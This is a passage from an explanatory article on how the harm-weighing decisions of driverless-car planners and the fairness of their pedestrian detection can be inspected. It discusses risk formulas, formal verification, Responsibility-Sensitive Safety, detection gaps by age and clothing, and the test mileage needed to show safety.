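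For *p*, a neural network predicts where each road user will be, as a most likely path with a cloud of uncertainty around it. The planner works out how much of the cloud its own car would overlap. For *s*, it first computes the sudden change in speed that a collision would force on road user A:

Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2 *v*<sub>A</sub> *v*<sub>B</sub> cos α),

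where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. The same collision is therefore very harmful to one party and almost harmless to the other, without anyone having chosen a weight.

A logistic curve converts Δ*v* and the part of the vehicle struck into the probability of an injury that doctors grade as serious or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to fit one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age and sex. They also declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so all injuries graded serious or worse count the same, and a crash that would break a thigh bone can score as high as one that would kill.

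Five principles then govern the choice:

- **Overall risk:** the planner minimises the average risk across everyone in the scene.
- **Equality:** it penalises differences in risk between people.
- **Worst-off:** it penalises the greatest injury that anyone could suffer on a path, however unlikely that injury is.
- **Responsibility:** it discounts the risk of those who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule or by bringing a heavy vehicle into traffic.
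- **Maximum acceptable risk:** it rejects any path above a set risk as long as a better one exists. If none does, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and looks only at risk.

Inspection can catch errors in the responsibility discount, for example. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the discount below 100 per cent, since the planner would otherwise ignore the risk to a person who had made a mistake. They also designed it so that the planner never favours a manoeuvre because it puts that person in more danger. This requires the discount to be on the same scale as the risk it reduces. If a programmer averaged the overall risk over ten people but forgot to average the discount, any discount above 10 per cent would make the planner favour endangering the person at fault. A reviewer could find this mistake in an afternoon, whereas test drivers might never encounter the situation that exposes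 it.

Reviewers can inspect the decision rule because the code is public, and Geisslinger, Trauth and Pfab supply a script with it that extracts the risk values from the planner's log files. However, Geisslinger and colleagues left the most important numbers, the weights of the principles and the maximum acceptable risk, for society to settle. They ran their tests with equal weights. Geisslinger later obtained weights from a survey for his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which makes the choice less arbitrary but subject to the weaknesses of surveys.

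### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were hand-made to be dangerous. They also ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that took no account of risk. They then compared the hundred highest risks each planner caused for each group of road users. The ethical planner kept its own car about as safe as the selfish one did, and it put other people at clearly lower risk, above all pedestrians and cyclists. Vulnerable road users still carried more risk than anyone else because they suffer more in a collision.

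The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Geisslinger and colleagues found that total injuries to people outside the car were similar under the ethical and selfish planners. They attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes, and considered the overall pattern confirmed. But the risk values come from the same model the planner uses to minimise risk, so lower values mainly show that the minimising works. The crashes were the only independent check, and they were inconclusive on the most important comparison, between the ethical and selfish planners.

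The other road users in these simulations followed fixed tracks and did not react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the evaluation. In February 2023, their university was still planning the first tests on real streets, with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

Later work also casts some doubt on the estimates of *p*. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used the same prediction network in their own planner. They noticed that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first few moments of each prediction. Whenever a prediction implied too much acceleration, they assumed instead that the road user would keep its speed and rate of turn.

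The software calculates risk by adding up probability over a grid of points. If a prediction is very confident, nearly all the probability can fall between two grid points, and the computed risk is then zero even when the car hits something. The researchers avoided this by never letting the uncertainty drop below a minimum. The formula is correct, so reading it would not reveal the problem, and an assessor also has to inspect the code that computes it.

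### Whose risk counts

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that earlier planners, including that of Geisslinger and colleagues, estimate every risk from the driverless car's own viewpoint. For example, a driverless car might overtake a slower car through the slower car's blind spot and pull in ahead. The driverless car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver, who has only just seen it, may brake or swerve.

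Their planner therefore estimates both the risk to its own car and the risk to each other road user, and can minimise its own risk, the others' risk or the average of the two. They compared these settings in 683 simulated scenarios. Minimising the average instead of only the car's own risk raised the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only the others' risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car at high risk and did not consistently make the others much safer.

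These percentages measure how the planner redistributes risk as it defines it, not how many injuries it avoids. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty about the car by hand, since few good models of it exist yet. The simulated drivers also did not react to the car, so the study could not capture crashes caused by a surprised driver braking badly. Still, the study shows that "minimise risk to everyone" leaves open whose information the risk estimate relies on, which an assessor should ask.

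### Five percentage points

In a 2023 critique that Tolksdorf and colleagues cite, Kirchmair and Paulo complained that the Munich planner's principles can conflict in some scenarios. An invented case shows how easily this happens.

A pedestrian steps out in front of a car, and a cyclist is riding alongside. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 0.8 chance of hitting the pedestrian, who would then have a 0.15 chance of serious injury. The pedestrian's expected harm is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, and the cyclist is safe. If the car swerves, the chance of hitting the pedestrian drops to 0.2, which gives 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. But the car now has a 0.25 chance of hitting the cyclist, whose chance of serious injury would be 0.40, and 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Leaving the car's occupants aside, four reasonable rules divide evenly:

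| What the planner minimises | Braking | Swerving | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | 0.12 | 0.13 | brakes |
| Expected harm to the person at greatest risk | 0.12 | 0.10 | swerves |
| Difference in expected harm between the two people | 0.12 | 0.07 | swerves |
| Worst possible injury, ignoring its probability | 0.15 | 0.40 | brakes |

Two of these rules could be described as protecting the worst-off person, but they give opposite answers. One protects the person with the highest expected harm, and the other protects the person who would be hurt most if hit. Geisslinger and colleagues use the second rule, which ignores probability, and soften it with an exponent that shrinks small values. With equal weights on overall risk, equality and worst injury, their formula makes the car brake in this case if the exponent is 3 and swerve if it is 4. A company could therefore publish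 all its ethical principles and the public still couldn't tell whether its car would brake or swerve.

The numbers fed into the rule matter just as much. Suppose a better injury study lowers the cyclist's chance of serious injury from 0.40 to 0.35. Swerving now gives 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.1175, just below the 0.12 for braking, so the planner that minimises total harm now swerves, even though its rule hasn't changed. It would do so for any chance below 0.36. If cyclists followed the pedestrian curve given earlier, the difference between 0.40 and 0.36 would correspond to less than 2 km/h of impact speed, and no planner can predict impact speed that precisely.

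In a single crash, the error matters little because the two options are almost equally bad, and picking the wrong one adds at most about 0.01 of expected harm. But every car in the fleet uses the same curve. If it underestimates injuries to cyclists, close decisions will go against cyclists every time, and the fleet will slowly shift risk onto them. Someone who inspects the decision rule therefore also needs the injury data behind it, with margins of error, and should ask how often a change within those margins reverses the car's choice.

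### Proving that software follows its rule

Reviewers can miss errors when they read code, and a planner can reach more situations than any reviewer could list. A program called a model checker works through every state the software can reach and checks whether a stated property holds in each one. If it finds no exception, the property is proved for that software, which is a much stronger result than passing any number of tests.

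Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied the technique to moral choices in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), with unmanned aircraft as their main example. Their software chooses among plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate, and the designers rank those principles by seriousness. The software may pick a plan that violates a principle only if every available plan violates one, and then it must pick the least bad. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to try every combination of reports that the software could receive about the outside world, and proved that its choice always obeyed this policy.

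Applied to a car, the proof could show that the software never mounts the pavement towards a bystander while it can still brake in its lane. But the proof assumes the labels are correct. If the sensors report an occupied pavement as empty, the plan "mount pavement" carries no label, and the software picks it while still complying with the policy. In the case of the pedestrian and the cyclist above, both plans put a person at risk and so violate the same principle. A ranking of principles cannot separate them without bringing back the probabilities and injury estimates.

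Scale also limits this approach, which suits a compact decision-making program that reasons with a modest number of yes-or-no beliefs. Positions and speeds vary continuously, and a large neural network has far too many possible states for a checker to go through. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) accept that models of traffic have to stay abstract, and they use formal methods earlier, during design. Developers model the goals, beliefs and possible actions of a car and a cyclist, then have a computer search for reachable situations in which the goals conflict. The search might show that a car can pass a cyclist legally and still frighten her. The developers would then take that case to cyclists and ask what distance they want. This helps developers find out what the rule should cover, but it doesn't prove anything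 about a finished planner.

### A proof about distance

Another kind of proof avoids weighing harm. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving technology, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wrote common-sense driving rules as mathematics: keep a safe distance, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, slow down where the view is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

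The best-known part gives the smallest safe distance behind another car:

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub> ρ + ½ *a* ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ *a*)² / (2 *b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2 *b*<sub>max</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> is the speed of the car behind and *v*<sub>f</sub> that of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst at every point. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at *b*<sub>max</sub>. For the response time ρ, the car behind does not brake and even accelerates at *a*. After that it brakes, but only at the gentler rate *b*<sub>min</sub>. The two middle terms therefore cover the extra distance and speed that the car gains before it responds, and the last term subtracts the distance that the car in front needs to stop.

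For two cars travelling at 50 km/h, with illustrative values of ρ = 1 second, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> = 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 34 metres. The proof works by induction, moving step by step from one moment to the next. If the car has a safe distance now, and starts braking as the rule demands whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum, it will still be able to stop in time at the next moment and at every later one, so it can never run into the car in front.

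All of this depends on the assumed values. On a wet road the brakes may slow the car at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, which raises the safe distance to 45 metres. A car that keeps to 34 metres can then hit the one in front, even though the mathematics is correct. It can also hit it if the sensors misjudge the gap, or if the car in front hits something and stops faster than its brakes alone would allow. The developer also has to assume a top speed for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, and a running child may exceed it.

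The developer also can't assume the worst everywhere, because traffic would slow to a crawl, as the car did in the simulated drive past the motorhomes. Whoever chooses *b*<sub>min</sub> or a pedestrian's assumed top speed is again deciding how much danger to accept in order to reduce delay. The decision is easy to inspect because the model reduces it to a few physical quantities that a regulator could look up, dispute and fix by law.

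The proof also guarantees only that the car will not *cause* a collision, with blame defined by the model's rules. A driver who runs a red light can still hit it. The model contains no injury curve and does not compare victims, so it offers little guidance once a crash is unavoidable. It allows the car to swerve to avoid a collision as long as this causes no other. With the pedestrian ahead and the cyclist alongside, the car would have to brake, as it would under the duty of care described by Gerdes and colleagues. If a burst tyre left the car sliding towards one of two blameless people, the model would give no rule for choosing between them.

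### Planners with no harm term to inspect

Conventional planners, like neural networks, can lack an injury term. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses a conventional planner that scores a path by its length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and compliance with traffic rules, but not by injury. The paper adds a supervisor that rates from 0 to 1 how well the car's behaviour suits a cyclist ahead, the person in the car, and the policymaker who wants cars to stay in lane. If a rating falls below its threshold, the car has to plan again. An inspector would find the weighing of interests in the thresholds, for instance in how many seconds the person in the car must wait behind the cyclist before impatience counts as a reason to overtake.

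In a learned planner, nobody sets such thresholds directly. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network drives in a simulator, gains points for good results, loses points for bad ones, and gradually changes to score higher. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, combined this method with the harm formula of Geisslinger and colleagues. Their network gains points for progress and a smooth ride, while a separate limit caps the average risk it may cause. They trained it in 1,300 scenes from traffic that Waymo recorded in six American cities, and tested it on 75 scenes not used in training.

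| Training (strictest limit on risk) | Risk to the car itself | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on risk | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Full method, counting only the car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Full method, counting everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Without memory of past moments, own risk | 0.044 | 0.158 |
| Without memory of past moments, everyone's risk | 0.046 | 0.213 |

With the full method, counting everyone's risk protected other people best and also protected the car. Li and Okhrin take this as a sign that considerate driving benefits both sides. At the loosest limit, though, the selfish version was slightly safer for the car. In the bottom rows, where Li and Okhrin removed the part of the network that remembers earlier moments, the version trained to protect everyone put other people at more risk than the selfish version did. An assessor therefore cannot tell how a trained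 car drives by reading its training objective.

An inspector can still learn from reading the objective. In the points system that Li and Okhrin used, the network gains 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Because there is also a limit on risk, the network does not treat hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road alike in every respect, but an inspector would want to know why the two penalties are equal. The limit applies to average risk, so a network can satisfy it while causing high risk on rare occasions, provided that it causes very little the rest of the time.

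After training, the network no longer uses the harm formula. It takes in the positions and speeds of nearby road users and outputs a target speed, a sideways shift and a planning time. It doesn't output a collision probability or an injury estimate that anyone could check against the facts. The test was also easier than real driving. Li and Okhrin assumed that perception was reliable, and they calculated risk using the actual future paths of pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings, with some noise added. A car in traffic would have to predict those paths.

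### Learning the ranking from people

Developers can ask people which of two outcomes they prefer and train the planner on the answers, much as companies train chatbots, instead of writing an objective. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this on 200 invented emergencies in which braking could not prevent a collision. The software could keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook gave the right answer for each case under a rule of minimising casualties. Training used 160 cases and testing used 40.

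The software agreed with the codebook in 42.5 per cent of the test cases when trained mostly on human preferences, and in up to 90.3 per cent when trained without them. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that people favour self-sacrifice and dislike directing harm towards someone, even when doing so would save lives, and that the software learned these preferences accurately.

The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two students supplied all the preferences. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 cases, so software that always swerved left would have scored about 50 per cent and beaten the trained version, which never swerved left. A preference for heroism or inaction does not obviously explain why the trained version would swerve right but not left, but a fault in training might. The two scores may also not be comparable, because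 no whole number of correct answers out of 40 test cases gives 90.3 per cent. The software did not drive, even in simulation, since each case was a list of 40 numbers leading to a single decision.

Mbrice and colleagues describe their codebook's rule as minimising total casualties, but its answers count only pedestrians. A car trained to match it perfectly would give no weight to its passengers' lives. Reviewers can see this mismatch because Mbrice and colleagues published how they made the labels. A similar mismatch in a company's private training data could go unnoticed.

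### Weights inferred from behaviour

If a network has no explicit weight to read, testers can try to infer one from its behaviour. Suppose they repeatedly test a learned planner on the case of the pedestrian and the cyclist, varying the chance of hitting the cyclist, and find that it swerves only when this chance is below 0.18. A planner that minimised total harm with equal weights would swerve whenever the chance was below 0.225. The tested planner may weight a cyclist's injury 1.25 times as heavily as a pedestrian's, or it may weight both equally but estimate the cyclist's chance of serious injury, if hit, at 0.50 rather than 0.40. Multiplying the weight by the chance of injury gives the same result in both cases, so the planner behaves the same way.

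Testing of this kind cannot show whether the software gives one person's life more weight or predicts worse injuries for that person, and the difference sometimes matters in law. If the people differed in age, a heavier weight would plainly break the European ban, while a higher injury estimate might be defensible as a medical fact. If testers change only the clothes or sex of a simulated pedestrian and the car changes its path, they can still conclude that the software is reacting to something it should ignore, whatever the reason. But to find out whether a network ranks people or only misjudges their injuries, an assessor would have to look inside it.

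### What companies disclose

Companies that run or sell automated driving have published very little about how their planners weigh harm. Waymo describes its architecture in some detail, including the layer that checks each proposed path, but gives no weights or injury curve for the planner. Its researchers publish injury-risk models, which they use to judge how severe a crash was or would have been, but Waymo has not disclosed whether its cars run anything similar. Tesla says it gave up the modular approach because human values are difficult to codify, which suggests that it has no written table of weights to disclose.

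Engineers in the field have at least considered such a table. In 2014 Google, whose driverless-car project later became Waymo, obtained a patent entitled *Consideration of Risks in Active Sensing for an Autonomous Vehicle*. It describes a car stuck behind a lorry that hides a traffic light. To decide whether to edge sideways for a better view, the car multiplies the probability of each bad event by a number for how bad it would be, and hitting a pedestrian gets a higher number than being hit by an oncoming car. This is essentially the expected-harm formula. However, the patent does not show that any car on the road has ever used it.

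Waymo's checking layer may be the most promising target for inspection. A fixed set of limits is small enough to read, and engineers could prove parts of it in the manner of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety even if the network that proposes the paths stays opaque. The layer can veto a path that breaks a rule, but when two paths both pass, or when an emergency leaves none that does, the network or some emergency routine must choose, and the public descriptions do not cover how that choice works. Geisslinger recommends in his thesis an obligation to report and disclose. A company whose planner has explicit weights could meet it with a few pages of numbers, while one using a network trained end to end would first have to work out what to report.

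## Tests of whether people are detected

A planner can weigh harm only to people the software has detected. Someone the sensors have missed adds nothing to the sum of *w* × *p* × *s*, so a path that would hit her gets the same score as one along an empty road.

### Measures of detection

Most of the fairness tests use street photographs. Annotators draw a box round every pedestrian by hand, and a detector, usually a neural network, draws its own boxes and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. A pedestrian counts as detected if the area shared by the hand-drawn box and one of the detector's boxes is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The miss rate is the proportion of pedestrians not detected.

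The share of pedestrians a detector misses depends on its confidence threshold, the score a detection needs before it counts, so a miss rate means little without it. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on pictures of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. One of them, a small version of the general-purpose detector YOLOv12, missed 20 per cent of the pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25 and 62 per cent at 0.75. A lower threshold detects more people but also mistakes more postboxes and shadows for people, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow risks being hit from behind.

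Tests on single photographs also don't measure how soon the software detects a pedestrian. Under the braking assumptions of Graubohm and colleagues, a car travelling at 50 km/h has just enough room to stop for a pedestrian who comes into view 28.7 metres ahead. If the software takes half a second longer to notice her, the car hits her at about 34 km/h, and her risk of severe injury is 19 per cent according to the injury curve fitted to Tefft's figures. Testers therefore also need the distance and time at first detection, which they can get from recorded drives or a test track.

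A car must also recognise when people in successive images are the same person. Tracking software gives each person an identity number, which should stay the same from one image to the next. A common measure of tracking, HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), is roughly the geometric mean of a score for finding people and a score for keeping their identities. When the software loses an identity, it can also lose its estimate of where the person is heading. Before the fatal Uber crash of 2018, for example, the software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian and discarded her earlier positions each time.

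### Skin tone, sex and age

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, compared detection of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in American street scenes. They tested eight versions of two standard detectors and scored them by average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false alarms across all thresholds. When the detector's box had to overlap the real one by the usual 50 per cent, the average score was 92.0 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 per cent for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was 75 per cent, the scores were 67.1 and 55.9. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately round darker-skinned people, which could give the car's planning software the wrong position for them.

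The sample included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a gap of five percentage points would require about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

A larger study's results on skin tone changed between versions. The first version, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), reported that eight detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often, by 7.52 percentage points on average. King's College London publicised this under the headline *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. In the revised version, published in a journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians more often, by an average of 0.44 points, but this gap was not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors did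 show a significant gap, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often. The finding that detectors miss children more often than adults has held up.

For the revised version, Li and colleagues used 8,311 photographs from four collections. Two annotators independently judged each pedestrian's age group and sex, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden, so these were fairly easy cases. The average miss rates of the eight detectors were:

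| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

If a developer reported only one miss rate for all pedestrians, readers could hardly tell from it whether the detector missed children. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. The miss rate for adults and children together was 24.3 per cent, and it would have risen only to 26.0 per cent if the detectors had missed every child.

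A more accurate detector can have a wider gap between its miss rates for children and adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate in the study, missed 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children. PRNet, the weakest, missed 45 per cent of adults and 61 per cent of children. Faster R-CNN is therefore safer for children than PRNet, even though it misses them about five times as often as it misses adults.

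At night, six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men, but by day there was almost no difference. The night figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 70 children, and it could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children partly because they appear smaller in the image. Suppose a detector registers people only once they reach a certain height in the image, and it first detects a 1.75-metre adult at 40 metres. It would not detect a 1.20-metre child until the child was 27 metres away. At 50 km/h the car needs 28.7 metres to stop, so it would stop in time for the adult but hit the child.

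### Hidden legs, wheelchairs and canes

Parked cars often hide a pedestrian's legs while leaving her head and shoulders in view. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested detectors on photographs in which annotators had marked 17 joints on each person as visible or hidden. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, a hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for a joint in the upper body and 4.7 for a part of the head. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back, and a person crossing in front of a car is usually seen from the side. A child who steps out between two parked cars may have all three disadvantages of being small, side-on and partly hidden.

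The differences between detectors were again large. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate, and hidden legs raised it by only about 6 points. Much of the problem therefore comes from particular detectors and how their developers trained them, so a regulator has reason to demand results for the detector actually in the car.

Standard collections of street photographs label wheelchair users only as pedestrians. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and labelled more than 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors on some of the images and tested them on the rest. YOLOX, the best overall, had an average precision of 72 per cent for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44 per cent for pedestrians without aids, and 9 per cent for people with canes.

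Liu and colleagues found that the detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians, so the low score for canes includes many cases in which the software detected the person and missed only the cane. In those cases a car would still brake, although it might overestimate how fast the person can cross.

Tracking was less stable. One test video contained 35 real tracks, but the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451 identities, about 13 for each real one. On a second video, with 17 real tracks, the best combination produced 34. A planner that received the first set of tracks would repeatedly have to re-estimate how fast each person was moving.

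The volunteers were graduate students without disabilities, and the camera stood on a pole four metres high, far above the height of a car's cameras. The study shows that a detector can learn to recognise wheelchair users if developers give it enough examples, but not whether any car on the road has learned to do so.

### Reflective clothing at night

Track tests on complete cars measure whether the car slows down, so the result covers everything from the sensors to the brakes. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests by an American institute, funded by insurers, on three 2023 models with automatic emergency braking. Each car approached a crossing dummy at 25 mph in the dark. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every trial but one. With low beams, the other two cars cut their speed on average by:

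| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V, unlit road | Honda CR-V, lit crosswalk | Mazda CX-5, unlit road | Mazda CX-5, lit crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The crosswalk was lit to the level that American federal guidance recommends. Road workers wear reflective strips on their arms and legs because human drivers quickly recognise the moving pattern as a person. With those strips on the dummy, neither car slowed, even in conditions where the Mazda had lost most of its speed for a dummy in black. IIHS could not explain the failure. This kind of test cannot show whether the camera missed the dummy, the software rejected it as a false alarm, or the system recognised it but did not trigger the brakes.

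In its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the American motoring association AAA tested four newer cars, including a Tesla Model 3. At night, they avoided 60 per cent of collisions, compared with none when AAA ran the same test on other cars in 2019. High-visibility clothing did not worsen results in daylight, but its effect at night varied by car, from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. According to AASHTO Journal, a publication for state highway departments, more than 75 per cent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen after dark, so night results deserve more weight than daytime results.

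None of the seven cars was driverless, and their makers expect a human driver to brake. Still, the tests show that reasonable-looking clothing can make a system that passes the standard test fail, and that an outside tester can discover this with a dummy on a dark road. IIHS can buy a Honda to test, but Waymo does not sell its taxis, so a similar independent test of them would need the company's cooperation or an order from a regulator.

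### Sensor fusion and repeated looks

Developers have a serious reply to the photographic studies by Li and colleagues and Khoshkdahan and colleagues, which tested research detectors on single camera images. A driverless car may combine cameras, lidar and radar, and it has many chances to detect the same person. Lidar also registers any solid surface in its view, so a planner can treat an unidentified shape in the lane as an obstacle and brake for it.

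Checking several images in a row makes a detector much less likely to miss someone, if each image is an independent chance to detect them. With the average miss rates above and ten images a second, a detector would miss an adult in five consecutive images 0.08 per cent of the time and a child 1.6 per cent of the time. It would detect almost everybody within half a second, but it would be about 20 times as likely to miss a child as an adult, compared with about twice as likely in a single image. Real misses are not independent, because a child who is small and half hidden in one image is usually still small and half hidden a tenth of a second later, so the true benefit of repeated images is smaller.

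Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it much less than it affects a camera. But a child with half an adult's visible area also reflects about half as many laser points. Braking for unidentified shapes prevents some collisions, but it gives the planner no information about how the shape will move. The developer also has to limit such braking so that the car does not stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

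Public evidence supports parts of this reply. The papers confirm that the tests used single images, and Waymo has published a description of its three kinds of sensor. Other companies' cars may have fewer kinds of sensor data to combine. Tesla's, for example, rely on cameras. Waymo's account of prompt detection in the Santa Monica crash is encouraging, but it concerns one child and comes from the company. A description of the sensors does not show that they close the gap between children and adults. To show that, a developer would have to publish miss rates and first-detection distances by group for the complete system. In the King's College London release, the researchers asked manufacturers for this kind of openness about how their detectors perform.

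### Unequal treatment without a rule

A planner can use the same *w* for everyone, as the EU ban on weighting by personal characteristics requires, and still treat children worse. Until the software detects a child, it counts her expected harm as zero, as if her *w* were zero. If it detects her half a second later than it would an adult, it ignores her expected harm for that extra half-second.

Confidence scores can have a similar effect on people the software has found. Suppose a car must steer towards either an adult or a child, and each would face a 0.30 chance of being hit and a 0.20 chance of serious injury if hit. The detector gives the adult a confidence of 0.9 and the child 0.6. If the planner treats these scores as the probability that a person is there, the adult's expected harm is 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.054 and the child's is 0.036. The car steers towards the child, although its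 code contains no rule about age. Scores differ between groups in practice. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested one detector at confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.75. As the threshold rose, the gap in miss rate between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points, so the detector was giving lower scores to the people seen from the side.

This gap can arise without anyone intending it. Training usually counts every example equally, and Wilson and colleagues' data had 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, so errors on the larger group could have up to 3.5 times as much influence on what the network learned. When they tripled the weight of darker-skinned people in training, the score with the strict overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3 per cent for that group and from 59.8 to 63.4 per cent for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed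 only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, which is small enough that it could be chance variation between training runs.

A manufacturer could argue that a detection gap does not breach the ban, because the software weighs nobody by age. The ban's wording partly supports this argument, but the child faces the same danger as under a forbidden rule. An assessor can look for such gaps without requiring the car to judge anyone's age in traffic, since only the test data need age labels.

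## Test driving and the arithmetic of rare events

Photographs and crossing dummies test whether a car notices people, while a test drive puts the complete car among road users who behave as they please. Testers can drive the car a long way and count what goes wrong, but serious harm is rare per mile even when people drive. It therefore takes an enormous distance to show that a driverless car causes less serious harm than human drivers do. Crashes that force a choice between victims are even rarer.

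### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small probability *F* of killing someone in every mile, and no mile affects the next. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − *F*, and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A clean record is good evidence only if a car as dangerous as *F* would probably have spoiled it. For a confidence level *C*, such a car should have a chance of no more than 1 − *C* of a record this clean:

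(1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F* when *F* is tiny, gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that it averages at least a given distance between failures, a car has to drive about three times that distance without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is 3.0. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering its first 1,000 miles without a failure, but only a 5 per cent chance of covering 3,000.

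Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a car at the benchmark rate or worse would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a record. It does not mean that the car has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

### The RAND calculation

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this arithmetic to US figures for human driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research institute RAND. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To convert miles into years, they imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, which comes to 21.9 million miles a year. Google's test fleet, then one of the best known, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

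| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
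| The car's rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row uses the zero-failure formula. The 8.8 billion miles is calculated from the relative uncertainty of a count of *x* random events, which is about 1.96/√*x*. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.2 requires observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

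For the bottom row, let *H* be the human rate and *A* the fraction by which the car improves on it. Then

*n* = (1 − *A*) (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² / (*A*² *H*),

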